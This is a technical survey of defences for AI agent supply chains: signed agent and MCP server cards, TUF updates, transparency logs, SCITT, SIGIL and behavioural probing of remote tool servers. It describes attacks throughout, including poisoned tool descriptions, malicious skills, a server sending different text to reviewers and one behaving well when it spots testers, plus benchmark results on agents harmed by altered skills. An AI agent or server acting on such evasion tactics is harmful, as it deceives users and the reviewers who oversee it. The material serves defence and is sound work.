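Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents built by different companies work together. Each agent has an agent card that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Someone who replaces the card can send other agents to a different address or remove the login requirement.

An encrypted web connection protects the card only in transit. *Card signing*, part of the documentation for the AG2 agent toolkit, explains that a signature stays with the card, so a client can still check the signature after the card has been stored or passed through a registry. The development kits already include functions for signing and checking cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

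In version 1.0 of A2A, publishers may sign their cards but don't have to, and clients should check a signature if there is one, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* reports. An attacker could therefore replace a signed card with an unsigned one, and only a client that requires a signature would reject it.

The client also needs its own list of accepted signers. An A2A signature can include the URL of the key used to check it, so an attacker could sign a false card and link to their own key. Even a genuine key offers little protection if it is stored on the same website as the card, because someone who breaks into the site could replace both.

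As with pinning, the signer and client must first convert the card to the same sequence of bytes. A2A's rules also require both to leave out certain default values. If only one does, a genuine card will fail the signature check.

Signing is less settled for MCP server cards. Lumar describes their adoption as "early pilots". A separate proposal for finding MCP servers includes a signature on the discovery file. It is posted as a draft with the IETF, an internet standards body, but anyone can post a draft there, so the posting doesn't mean the IETF endorses it.

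A signed server card would protect the server's address but not the tool descriptions, since the card leaves out the tool list, as MCP Playground notes.

### What a valid signature does not show

*Signed text may still be harmful.* The people who uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub could have signed every one, since an ordinary login is enough to get a Sigstore certificate. Signatures might still have helped with the cleanup, because once ClawHub had caught one skill, it could have searched for everything else signed by the same account, though attackers can open more accounts. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) covers the related problem of a signed tool that leaks data.

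*The signer may not be the person the user trusts.* In 2021 an attacker used the developer's hijacked account to publish malicious versions of ua-parser-js, a JavaScript package with more than 7 million downloads a week. A Sigstore signature made through a stolen login would pass verification. The real owner would have to check Sigstore's public log to find the unexpected certificate.

An attacker can also gain a publisher's trust instead of stealing a password. McCann cites xz-utils, a widely used compression program that was backdoored in 2024 after years of social engineering aimed at its maintainer. The packages were signed, so checking their signatures would not have exposed the backdoor.

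*A remote server may run different code from the code its publisher signed.* A user can check the signatures on a server's card, tool descriptions and even published source code without learning which program produces the answers. The signed document in Attested Tool-Server Admission includes a version number, but the host cannot confirm that the server is running that version.

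## Delivering updates and withdrawing bad versions

A signature stays valid after the publisher has found a flaw in the file it covers. An attacker who controls a download server can therefore send users an old, flawed version of a skill with its genuine signature and withhold the fixed version. To prevent this, the host also needs a reliable way to learn which signed version is current.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for delivering updates securely. Work on it began in 2009, building on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF can protect any kind of file, so it would work for a skill folder as well as for a program. The installer uses TUF to check that a file is the right one before opening it, but still handles the installation itself.

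### Four roles and three attacks

TUF divides signing among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own metadata, a small file describing what the registry offers.

| Role | What its metadata contains | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys each role may use, and how many of them must sign | Offline |
| Targets | The digest and size of each file that users may install | Offline |
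| Snapshot | The current version number of all targets metadata | Offline |
| Timestamp | The digest and version number of the latest snapshot | Online, because a program signs it often |

A role's threshold is the number of its keys that must sign. If a role has three keys and a threshold of two, a thief with one key can't sign anything that users' software will accept. The targets role can also delegate part of its authority, so a registry could let each publisher sign only for its own skills.

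The metadata protects against three attacks that signatures alone would miss:

- *Rollback to an old version.* All metadata has a version number. The client remembers the last number it accepted and rejects anything lower.
- *Freezing on a stale version.* An attacker can keep sending the same genuine metadata so that the client never hears of a fix. All metadata therefore has an expiry date. Once the timestamp expires, the client stops trusting it and reports a possible attack. The user still lacks the update but at least knows that something is wrong.
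- *Mixing files from different releases.* An attacker could combine the new version of a payment skill with an old version of another publisher's helper skill, each with a valid signature. The snapshot prevents this by listing the versions that were current at the same moment.

### One update of a skill

Suppose a publisher releases version 1.4 of a skill for expense claims. The publisher has three keys, and two must sign.

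1. The publisher packs SKILL.md and its scripts into one file and enters the file's digest and size in its targets metadata. It raises the metadata's version number from 7 to 8 and signs with two keys.
2. The registry signs a new snapshot that lists version 8.
3. An automatic process signs a new timestamp that contains the snapshot's digest.
4. A user's host checks for updates. It first looks for newer root metadata, in case any keys have changed.
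5. The host downloads the timestamp and checks its signature, version number and expiry date.
6. It downloads the snapshot, compares its digest with the one in the timestamp, and checks that no version number in it has gone down.
7. It downloads the targets metadata and checks that two of the publisher's keys signed version 8.
8. It downloads the package, stopping at the stated size, and compares the digest. Only then can the installer open the file.

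The host needs a genuine copy of the root metadata before its first update, and TUF assumes that this copy came with the host. A host that pins skills would still ask the user to approve version 1.4, because its text has a new digest.

### When someone steals the keys

Someone who steals one of the publisher's three keys can't release a skill. The registry replaces the stolen key in the metadata that delegates authority to the publisher, and users' hosts receive the change at their next check.

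The timestamp key is easier to steal because it is online, but a thief can do less with it. A thief who also controls the user's connection could keep signing fresh timestamps for an old snapshot, which would hide new releases until the snapshot expired. The thief could also sign a timestamp with a very high version number, so that clients would mistake later genuine ones for rollbacks. Clients recover when the root role replaces the key, because they then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot.

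With two of the publisher's keys, the thief can sign a harmful version 1.5. If the registry publishes that version as usual, it passes every check. Delegation limits the damage to that publisher's skills, and the registry can end the damage by revoking the delegation.

The worst case is that someone steals enough root keys to meet the threshold, because they can then appoint new keys for every role. The registry would have to send users new root keys by some other route. The specification advises assuming that the attacker has already installed malware, and warns that "safely recovering from it is nearly impossible". Losing fewer root keys is much less serious, because the root role can replace them by signing new metadata with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. A host that has been offline for years can follow these changes one at a time.

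### What TUF would leave unprotected

TUF suits skills and locally installed MCP servers because both reach the user as files, while a remote server's code never reaches the user. Of the 49,562 entries in the official MCP registry on 24 October 2026, 31,326 (63%) were active and gave a remote address that clients could use directly, according to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026). Some of these servers may also offer a package to install. For the rest, a registry could use TUF only to distribute the approved tool descriptions.

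TUF would also deliver a harmful release if the real publisher signed it, as the developer of postmark-mcp could have done. Its rollback check would even have stopped a third party from sending users back to the clean version, though the registry itself could do so by listing the older file in new metadata with a higher version number.

TUF delivers a skill even if a reviewer wrongly approved it. It helps only after somebody notices the mistake, by giving the registry a dependable way to send out the correction.

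### Updates that don't take effect

A fix protects the user only if the agent runs it. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle changes to a skill's code, permissions or version. It used 388 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same user request, but one had everything in order and the other had something altered.

One case used a real fix from OpenClaw. The old version of a skill for packaging other skills put hidden version-control files, which can contain secrets, in the packages it built, and the new version left them out. After the update, the version record correctly showed the new version as active and selected. But the software had kept a handle, a stored reference to code it had already loaded, that still pointed to the old version. The finished package contained the right document along with a fake secret the researchers had planted. Neither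 the version record nor the document showed that the update had failed.

The researchers set 12 of 36 test runs to reuse the old handle after updates of this kind. All 12 ran the old version, and six of those caused harm. Because the researchers chose how many runs would reuse the handle, these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. In the other 24 runs, the software looked up the current code or checked the version before the call, and the new version ran every time. Hosts can prevent the problem in the same way.

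Replacing a skill's stored code after installation led to 161 additional harmful outcomes in 231 comparisons across 77 skills and three small models. Checking digests kept the replaced code from running.

In another 60 tasks, agents could inspect the installed versions and choose among them or use other tools. Zhang and colleagues ran the altered form of each task with 14 models, for 840 runs. The agents completed the user's task in 651 runs, but the attack also succeeded in 103 of these (about 16%), and a user who judged only by the finished work would have missed the harm.

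GPT-5.6-Sol completed 96.7% of these tasks without the attack succeeding, while Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.7%. Both models scored 82.0% on a separate set of tasks with malicious tool results, so a model that handles malicious tool results well may still do badly with changed skills. The hardest task required agents to switch to a read-only calendar skill after losing a permission, and they did this safely in only 20 of 70 runs.

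Zhang and colleagues also compared ways to repair a system after an incident, using two small Qwen models. They counted how many of 154 later tasks produced useful work without harm:

| Method of repair | Safe and useful results, out of 154 |
|---|---|
| Model chooses a repair from logs and version records | 76 |
| Model also sees which code actually ran | 101 |
| Fixed rule that checks digests only | 94 |
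| Fixed rule that checks digests and handles | 100 |
| Restore all approved skills and restart | 107 |

A simple rule did almost as well as a model, provided the host had recorded which code ran. Full restoration did better than the digest-only rule only in cases where every digest passed the check. In most of those cases, the agent had run an older version that was properly approved but defective. A digest check can't detect this, but full restoration installs the newest approved version whether or not anything looks wrong.

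### Skills published without update tools

Mature code registries have tools that keep packages current. A lock file records the exact version of every package a program uses, an update bot proposes newer versions, and automatic tests check each change. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that skill authors on ClawHub publish without these safeguards. The study examined all 48,682 skills there in March 2026 for honest mistakes, setting malicious skills aside. Of the skills that used npm packages, 69.6% had no lock file, while more than 90% of mainstream npm projects have one.

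The researchers could determine package versions for 3,128 skills. About half of these (1,555) used a version with a known vulnerability. In 78.3% of the 1,555, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. The share falls to 57.1% if only versions that authors chose themselves are counted. A fixed release was nearly always available at the time, so an automatic check at publication could have caught most of these cases.

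Li and colleagues checked the skills still listed six months later and found that 88.7% of the warnings still applied. Skill authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the affected skills had released a new version since the first check. Nearly a tenth of the warnings had disappeared even though the author had done neither. This may be because some skills don't specify a package version, so the scanner picked a newer one the second time.

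An agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills, so the danger is smaller than it first appears. Mistakes in skill authors' own code were more serious. Li and colleagues confirmed 315 skills in which outside input could end up running as a command, and they successfully exploited 21 of the 22 such flaws they tested in a sandbox. Updating a package doesn't fix this kind of flaw. The skill's author has to release a new version, and users have to install it.

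### When to adopt a new version

Automatic updates deliver fixes without effort by the user, and newer skills often work better. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traced the revisions of 3,159 skills and found that most changed a rule or procedure. In sandbox tests, agents took the required action more often with the revised skill. But automatic updates also let anyone who takes over a publisher's account reach every user at once. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) warns that even an honest update may repair some tasks and break others, and it recommends testing both kinds of task before adopting a new version.

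*Manual updates* give users a chance to inspect each change, but many never look. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,462 skills that developers had copied from skills.sh into their own projects. Developers had never edited 1,295 of the copies, and 40.2% of those had missed at least one later change to the original. Among 689 copies that developers had edited and whose originals had also changed, 429 had changed independently of the originals. Across both groups, roughly four in five of the copies whose originals changed did not incorporate the change. Few of these changes are likely to have been security fixes, but the same users would have missed a fix.

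*Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that ClawHub was the only marketplace in its study to give version information. On the other marketplaces, a user can't easily tell whether an installed copy is out of date. The study also found that most of the software engineering skills on ClawHub had never changed after their first release, so their users had no updates to miss.

With *a waiting period*, the host installs a new version only after it has been public for some days, so that others have time to find problems. Earlier incidents give a rough idea of how long this takes. Researchers caught the Paperclip attacker's two Python packages within two hours, so a one-day wait would have been enough. A public database listed the harmful version of postmark-mcp after nine days, two days too late for a user with a one-week wait. The poisoned Paperclip skills stayed up for three weeks, so even a two-week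 wait would not have helped.

Waiting therefore works best on registries where someone scans new releases quickly. It also delays security fixes. A host could make an exception for them, but the registry should decide which releases qualify, because an attacker would call a harmful release a security fix. Waiting doesn't apply to remote servers, where the operator's changes take effect immediately.

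*Treating a changed endpoint as a new approval* applies when a remote server moves to a different host. Kraishan proposes that the registry treat such a move as a breaking release and that clients ask the user to approve the server again. This would cause few interruptions, since Kraishan counted 441 such moves in 37,160 version changes, or about one in 84. A company with 100 releases a month would see about one request a month. A change to the server's code would not trigger a request if the address stayed the same. Bharti points out that nobody has yet measured how often a live server's tools need rechecking.

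A company could combine these policies by waiting a week or two before installing ordinary skill updates, immediately installing fixes that the registry has confirmed, and requiring a new approval whenever a server moves.

### Withdrawing a bad skill

A registry can delete a skill's entry or leave it up with a warning. Some older package registries can also mark a single release as "yanked", which tells installers to avoid it. These measures mainly protect people who have not yet installed the skill. Installation usually copies the files to the user's disk, and the copy stays there unless the host checks back with the registry. Removing the Paperclip skills, for example, did not delete the copies users already had.

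MCP also has no mechanism to tell clients that a server's registry entry has changed, according to Kraishan. A remote server removed from the registry keeps its address, so hosts that already know the address can still connect to it.

TUF would make withdrawal more reliable. The registry could sign new targets metadata without the bad version, and hosts would then refuse to install it. Expiry dates would limit how long an attacker could hide the change. TUF leaves hosts to deal with copies already installed. But it lets registries attach extra information to each file, so a registry could add a withdrawal notice, and hosts could disable any installed skill whose digest had one.

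The host also has to check for such notices often enough. Zhu and Wang's ClosureBound rechecks a skill just before each protected action. It relies on an authoritative source, not the skill itself, and blocks the action if it can't get a current answer. This closes the gap between withdrawal and the next routine update, but agents can't carry out protected actions while that source is unavailable.

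Copies under other names are harder to reach. Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills on ClawHub, and about a fifth included copies by different authors. An alert tied to one digest would miss a copy with a single changed word. Li and colleagues suggest that registries group such skills so that one alert covers every copy in a group.

Registries also have to decide what to do about skills that are flawed but not malicious. Li and colleagues confirmed a serious weakness in 381 skills, which had 529,181 downloads between them. Six months after the researchers collected the data, 83% of the skills were still listed. Deleting them would take useful tools away from people, so the researchers recommend that the registry publish advisories, starting with the flaws that agents can reach.

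Once a host has disabled a malicious skill, it should restart the agent so that no stored handle keeps the old code running. The user should also replace any passwords and keys that the skill could have read. A remote server has no local copy to delete, but a company can block the server's address and cancel the access it granted to the server. The company can't recover data that the server's operator already has.

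## Recording artifacts in a transparency log

A host that pins a tool description can detect later changes to it, but it can't tell whether other users received the same text. A malicious server could send a poisoned description to one company and a clean one to everyone else, including reviewers. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public record whose operator can add entries but can't remove or alter any without leaving evidence. If hosts accept only logged descriptions, the server has to record the poisoned one publicly before the company's host will accept it.

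The best-known logs hold website certificates. A certificate authority confirms who controls a web domain, and browsers trust the certificates it issues. If the authority makes a mistake, or someone breaks into its systems, the wrong person can get a valid certificate for a bank's website. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue, so that the bank can look for certificates for its site that it never requested. The bank can then have a false certificate revoked, though the logs don't stop an authority from issuing one. The paper covers only certificates, but Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could record any kind of data.

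### Proving that an entry is in the log

The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each digest is computed from the two below it. With seven entries, the tree looks like this:

```
              root
           /        \
         k            l
       /   \        /   \
      g     h      i     j
     / \   / \    / \    |
    a   b c   d  e   f   |
    |   | |   |  |   |   |
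    1   2 3   4  5   6   7
```

The digest of entry 1 is a, the digest of entry 2 is b, and g is the digest of a and b joined together. Each higher node is computed the same way, up to the root, so changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root and the number of entries together, and the result is called the *signed tree head*.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree without sending the whole tree. Suppose a host has the text of entry 4. The log sends it c, g and l, and the host does the rest:

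1. It computes d from the text.
2. It combines c and d to get h.
3. It combines g and h to get k.
4. It combines k and l, and compares the result with the root in the signed tree head.

If the text differed by one character, the host would compute a different root. Laurie and colleagues put one marker byte in front of entries and another in front of joined digests, so nobody can pass off a digest from inside the tree as an entry.

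Each doubling of the log adds only one digest to the proof. For n entries:

digests needed = log₂(n), rounded up

The official MCP registry had 72,606 version records in August 2026. A tree with 17 levels has room for 131,072 entries, so a proof needs at most 17 digests. At 32 bytes each, that is 544 bytes, while a full list of the digests would take about 2.3 million bytes. The servers that Shi and colleagues collected had about 8.7 tools each. At that rate, a log with a separate entry for every tool in each version would have about 630,000 entries, and a proof would need 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

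A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown since an earlier tree head. Suppose the host last checked when the log had four entries and its root was k. The log now needs to send only l. The host combines k and l, and if the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. Other sizes take more digests, but at most one more than the limit for an inclusion proof. For the registry, the maximum would be 18 digests, or 576 bytes.

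### Witnesses and monitors

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, one for a chosen victim and one for everybody else. Each tree would pass every inclusion and consistency check, and only someone who compared the two would notice. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, leave the remedy to other work, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The usual remedy is to have independent *witnesses* countersign the tree heads. A witness stores the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only if a consistency proof from the log shows that the new tree extends the old one. A host can then require signatures from several witnesses before it accepts a tree head.

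If a host requires k signatures from n witnesses, two conflicting trees can both pass only if at least 2k − n witnesses sign both. When the host requires three signatures out of five, the log operator needs only one dishonest witness to get both trees accepted. Requiring four out of five raises that to three dishonest witnesses, but hosts could not get enough signatures whenever two witnesses were offline.

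Witnesses check how the log grows but don't read its entries. *Monitors* download new entries and look for anything unexpected, such as a release that the publisher didn't make. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) stresses that an entry is not trustworthy just because it is in a log, and that a log loses much of its value without monitoring. Somebody who steals a publisher's login can log a malicious release too, and the log only ensures that they can't hide it afterwards.

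### Logs already used for software

When a programmer adds a module to a project written in Go, Go's software computes the module's digest and stores it for later comparison. On its own, this would be trust on first use, which doesn't protect the programmer if the first download is already malicious. Go therefore also looks up the digest in its checksum database, a transparency log that covers all public Go modules. An attacker who wanted to give one programmer a special version would have to log it publicly. A service called GopherWatch alerts subscribers to new versions of a module.

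Sigstore records each signature in its log, Rekor. The main registries for Python, JavaScript and Java packages support Sigstore, according to Kalu and colleagues. Users can look up entries by public key or by artifact and request inclusion proofs (Sigstore, *Rekor*). A publisher can run rekor-monitor, which checks that nobody has altered old entries and reports new ones made under the publisher's identity. Trail of Bits has been preparing it for wider use. Anyone with a GitHub repository can now run it as an automatic job, but Rekor still lacks a simple subscription service like GopherWatch.

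Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announced a second version of the log with witnessing built in. That version now runs in production, but Sigstore's public service still uses version 1 by default, so publishers who keep the default settings don't get the built-in witnessing. Version 2 would break some existing client software, and so will the coming move to quantum-resistant cryptography. By waiting, Sigstore may spare users one of these two disruptions.

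### Checking a tool description

MCP has nothing comparable. *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that the protocol does not even require anyone to log tool calls. A log for tool definitions could work like this:

1. The publisher converts each definition to a fixed byte form, as for pinning, signs it, and submits it to the log with the server's address and a version number.
2. The log adds the entry and returns an inclusion proof.
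3. When a host requests the tool list, the server sends the proofs with it.
4. The host computes the digest of each definition it has received.
5. It checks that the entry with this digest belongs to this server and tool, that the proof leads to the signed root, and that enough witnesses have signed.
6. It passes the definition to the model only if every check succeeds.

The host must compute the digest itself. If it accepted the server's digest, the server could log a clean description and send that description's digest with a poisoned text. The host must also check the server's name, because otherwise an attacker could log the poisoned text under an obscure name that nobody monitors.

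With these checks in place, a server that sends one company a different description has to log both versions, so a monitor would see two current definitions of the same tool. Honest servers may also send different tool lists to different accounts, so the log should have an entry for each tool rather than each list. A monitor can then treat differences in which tools are listed as normal and investigate when one tool has two descriptions.

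Having the server supply the proofs also protects the host's privacy, because the host doesn't have to tell the log which tools it uses. Publishers' privacy is harder to protect. If the log holds only digests, a monitor can see that a second description exists but can't read it, whereas logging the full text lets anyone read about a company's internal tools. Public servers could reasonably be required to log their full text, while a company could keep a separate log for its own servers.

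An inclusion proof does not show that a description is current. A server could send a valid proof with a definition that the publisher has since replaced. To detect this, the host would have to ask for the tool's newest entry, or get the current version number through an update system such as TUF.

### Who would read the entries

An honest publisher has a reason to monitor its own name, because an unexpected entry may mean that someone has stolen its account. But the developer of postmark-mcp used their own account, so a monitor set to Postmark's identity would have found nothing. A monitor set to the name "postmark-mcp" could have alerted Postmark when the package first appeared, two days before the harmful version, but Postmark would have had to think of watching for its name on a registry where it had not published the package.

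When the server's operator is the attacker, only outsiders have a reason to check the log. In Bharti's data, 1.47% of registry entries changed on a typical day. At that rate, about 320 of the 21,643 servers in Kraishan's census would have changed entries each day. Reading them at ten minutes each would take more than 50 hours a day, and tool definitions probably change more often than the registry's short summaries. Monitors would have to rely on scanners to choose what people read, so they would miss some of the text that the scanners miss.

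Monitoring also takes time, and an agent can follow a poisoned description as soon as the host accepts it. A host could reduce this risk by refusing any definition that has been in the log for less than, say, two days. This waiting period would be harder to cheat than one based on the publisher's own dates, because the host could ask for a tree head that witnesses signed two days earlier and check that it covers the entry. During the wait, the user would do without the changed tool.

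### Designs for agents and skills

*The AGNTCY Agent Directory* describes a directory that addresses each record by its digest, so changing a record changes its address. Publishers can sign a record through Sigstore and enter the signature in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. In Muscariello and colleagues' design, clients can require proof of that entry before they accept a record, but publishers can still publish unsigned records if the log is unavailable. To protect the model, the host would still have to compare the tool definitions from the live server with the record.

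*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGIL, a system that lets an agent load only skills that have passed review. At least five auditors examine each skill by any method they like and vote on whether it is safe. Each vote counts in proportion to the auditor's reputation, and a skill needs 60% of the weighted vote to pass. The registry then stores the skill or its digest, along with the permissions the skill needs and a report naming the auditors. Skills can reach the agent only through a program called the loader, which fetches the approved version or checks a local copy against the stored digest, and blocks anything that differs.

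SIGIL also penalizes auditors for bad approvals. Auditors deposit tokens before they vote, and those who vote against the majority lose twice the basic reward for an audit. If new evidence later shows that an approved skill was malicious, the auditors who approved it lose the same amount and some of their reputation. Whoever supplied the evidence gets 30% of the money collected, the auditors who had objected get 40%, and the rest goes to a common fund. If a second audit upholds the approval, the challenger pays for that audit.

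Under these rules, an auditor can lose money for being right. Suppose five auditors with equal reputations review a well-disguised malicious skill, and three approve it. The two who objected each lose two rewards immediately. When the skill is later found to be malicious, the three approvers pay six rewards in total, of which each objector receives 1.2. Each objector is still 0.8 of a reward worse off than before the vote. An auditor who suspects that the others will miss something therefore has a financial reason to vote with them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that objectors may not recover their loss in money and add a bonus to the objectors' reputation. Their proof that honest voting pays best assumes that all the other auditors vote truthfully, so it does not cover this case.

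Shen and colleagues tested the review stage on 779 malicious and 300 harmless skills. Six scanning methods with one vote each missed 1.5% of the malicious skills and rejected 4.5% of the harmless ones. These error rates are low, but a registry with 100,000 mostly harmless skills would still wrongly reject about 4,500. The researchers caution that scanners helped choose and label the test skills, and that the fixed vote does not measure how a real committee of auditors would perform.

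The loader's results are more reliable because they depend on digests rather than judgement. The loader blocked all 250 altered local copies. When the registry ran on Tessera, the log software that also underlies the new version of Rekor, loading a skill took 66 milliseconds on average. The deposits and penalties need a blockchain as well, and the system needs enough auditors to review skills promptly.

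*agent-feed* is a signed history of changes that a server's publisher would keep next to its server card. Abdi (2026), in *agent-feed as the streaming history layer beneath Server Cards*, argues that a card shows only what the server offers now, but a company investigating a disputed purchase may need to know what it offered at the time. The feed would announce new addresses, changes to tool schemas and planned removals. Software that reads it must check each signature and raise an alarm if an old entry's content changes or if the live server does not match the feed.

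The publisher hosts the feed on its own website, and the proposal includes no outside log or witnesses. A dishonest publisher could therefore show different feeds to different readers or drop an entry before a new reader arrives. The signing key is on the same website, so someone who takes over the site controls the feed and the key. Also sending each entry to an independent log would fix the problem of altered histories, but a publisher could still leave a change out of the feed.

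### SCITT, a standard for logging any statement

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) describes SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a general design published by the IETF. The publisher or an outside reviewer signs a statement about a product, such as a list of components, the result of a security scan or an approval for release. A log service checks the signature, applies its admission rules and adds the statement to the log. It returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof that others can check offline.

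The service also logs its admission rules, so an auditor can later replay the entries and check that the service followed them. A publisher can register the same statement with several services and so depend less on any one of them. Statements about the same product can share an identifier. If everyone used the same identifier for a tool description, a host could find the publisher's text, a reviewer's approval and a later warning together.

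SCITT became a proposed standard in June 2026, but its use for agents is at an early stage. The IETF working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, showed 39 related documents in late November. Fifteen had "agent" in their titles, none of which the group had adopted. Most of the fifteen deal with records of what an agent did. One, from early November, covers the origin of agent packages, which is closer to the problem of instruction artifacts.

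| System | What it records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Go's checksum database | Digests of public Go modules | In use |
| Rekor | Signatures made through Sigstore | In use |
| AGNTCY directory | Descriptions of agents and servers, with optional Rekor entries | Reference implementation |
| SIGIL | Approved skills and their audit reports | Research prototype |
| agent-feed | Changes that a server's publisher announces | Proposal with sample code |
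| SCITT | Any signed statement | Published standard; uses for agents still in draft |

Rekor could already hold signatures on skill files and tool definitions if publishers signed them. None of these systems routinely collects the definitions that remote MCP servers send, so a host that required log entries today would have to block almost every server.

### When the log contains a bad approval

If a reviewer wrongly approves a poisoned description, nobody can delete the log entry, so the inclusion proof remains valid even after the reviewer discovers the error. The reviewer has to add a second entry that withdraws the approval, and hosts have to check for it. A host that checks only for inclusion would keep accepting the poisoned text.

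The log is more useful for finding out who was responsible. If reviewers log their approvals, each entry shows who approved which text and when, so nobody can later remove an approval or claim to have objected. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable."

Responsibility is harder to assign when the harm comes from outside the logged text. SIGIL's loader would have accepted the skill that AIR used in its test, because AIR changed only the linked page. SIGIL would need a rule on whether auditors who approved such a skill should lose their deposits. If they did, auditors would have a reason to reject skills that depend on outside pages. That might be the right result, but it would also exclude many legitimate skills.

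A public log of artifacts doesn't show which agents used them, so a company needs its own records of that. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a program that records each action of an agent along with the digests of the skills and packages loaded at the time. After a reviewer withdraws an artifact's approval, the company could search these records for its digest and find out what the affected agents had done. Each entry contains the digest of the previous entry, and the program regularly publishes a summary digest to a blockchain, so later edits are detectable. In tests, the program added about 48 microseconds per action.

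The recorder may miss some actions, and once an attacker controls the computer, new entries may be false. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider ordinary protected storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. A transparency log may be the cheapest choice for two companies that have agreed on an auditor. The researchers recommend a blockchain only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance whom to trust.

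### When only the behaviour changes

A log of tool descriptions gets no new entry if a remote server starts copying emails but keeps its description the same. The digest still matches, the old proof is still valid, and every witness has signed correctly. If definitions included the API contract digest that Bhatt and colleagues propose, a changed contract would produce a new entry, but a server can copy emails without changing its contract.

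A log that covered installed packages would have received an entry for version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp. A monitor could then have compared that version's code with the previous version's and found the added line. For a remote server, somebody would have to log evidence about the server's behaviour, such as test results or an attestation, which is a signed statement from the server's hardware about the code the server is running.

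SCITT already allows such entries, and the AGNTCY directory lets people attach signed evaluations to a record. An October 2026 draft on the SCITT list proposes a format in which third parties record both what a supplier declared and what they themselves measured. Logging the results would prevent a tester from quietly removing a favourable report after an incident. Investigators could also use the dated results to narrow down when the server changed.

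The value of these entries depends on who signs them. The operator knows its server best but has the most to gain from a false report. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that the company running an agent sign the records of the agent's actions and that an independent custodian keep the log. If server reports were handled the same way, the operator could not rewrite them but could still submit false ones, because the custodian vouches only for having received them. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) likewise distinguishes who signed a record from who approved the action.

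Independent testers are more credible, and a registry or a group of large customers could pay for them. But they see only the answers the server gives them, and an operator that recognises a tester can behave well during the test. Publishing the test questions in the log would make testers easier to recognise. Testers could instead log only a digest of the questions at first and reveal the questions later, which would prove that they had not changed them to fit the answers.

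SIGIL's penalties would be difficult to apply to these testers. Anyone can re-examine an approved skill, because the registry keeps the exact text or its digest. Nobody can repeat a test on a remote server as it was at the time, so a tester's false report would be hard to disprove, and an operator could dismiss a true one. Having the server sign each result together with the question would settle some of these disputes, because the tester could log both and the operator could not plausibly deny having sent the answer. But the operator would have to agree to sign, and a signed answer would not show whether the server had also copied the user's email.

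## Checking whether a server still behaves as it did when approved

Suppose a weather server starts returning false forecasts but its tool descriptions stay the same. Any check computed only from that text, whether a digest, a signature, a log entry or a scanner with fixed rules, gives the same result before and after the change, so better scanners or stronger signatures can't detect it. The host has to examine something else, such as the server's answers or evidence about the code that produces them.

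*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could pick a genuine tool out of a group that included impostors with the same description and input schema but different answers. The digest of the definition matched every tool in the group, so a program that relied on it could only guess. It picked the genuine tool 49.9% of the time against one impostor and 10.0% of the time against eight. A program that compared the tools' answers with trusted ones was right about 95% of the time against eight. The benchmark was fairly easy, since the researchers kept only cases in which at least one impostor gave distinguishable answers, and comparing only the type and length of the answers worked almost as well.

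### Alexa skills that changed after certification

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had this problem years before MCP existed. An Alexa skill is a voice application from an outside developer, unrelated to SKILL.md files. Amazon holds the skill's settings and the phrases it responds to, but the program that composes the replies can run on the developer's own server. MCP divides remote tools in much the same way.

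In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, presented in February 2021, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues found that Amazon re-certified a skill whenever its developer changed the settings or phrases, but not when the developer changed the code on the server. They confirmed this with their own trip-planning skill. After Amazon certified and published it, they changed the server's code so that the skill asked users for a phone number, supposedly to text them the itinerary. The change triggered no new review. The researchers collected no user data and reported the problem to Amazon. They recommended that Amazon recheck the code's behaviour at random intervals.

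Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?* that Amazon repeated some tests of skills after publication, but only periodically and for a limited time, and that it missed some changes. Repeated tests of a tool server therefore need to be hard to predict and to continue for as long as people use the server.

Today's skill registries have a similar gap. Koc and colleagues note that none of the three scanners they compared on ClawHub fully observes what an agent does when it runs a skill.

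### Comparing new answers with approved ones

ProbeID, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, tests a tool against a behavioural reference, meaning a stored set of test inputs and trusted responses. It works like this:

1. When a reviewer approves a tool, a program generates up to 512 test inputs from the tool's input schema. They include extreme values and different combinations of optional fields. The program sends them to the trusted server and stores the answers.
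2. It removes details that change on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the remaining fields in a fixed order.
3. Before an agent uses the tool, the program secretly draws a random sample of the stored inputs and sends them to the current server.
4. It scores each new answer against the stored one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and takes the average.
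5. If the average is above a threshold, it refuses the tool. If several servers offer the tool, it picks the one closest to the reference, and abstains when the two closest are too similar to separate.

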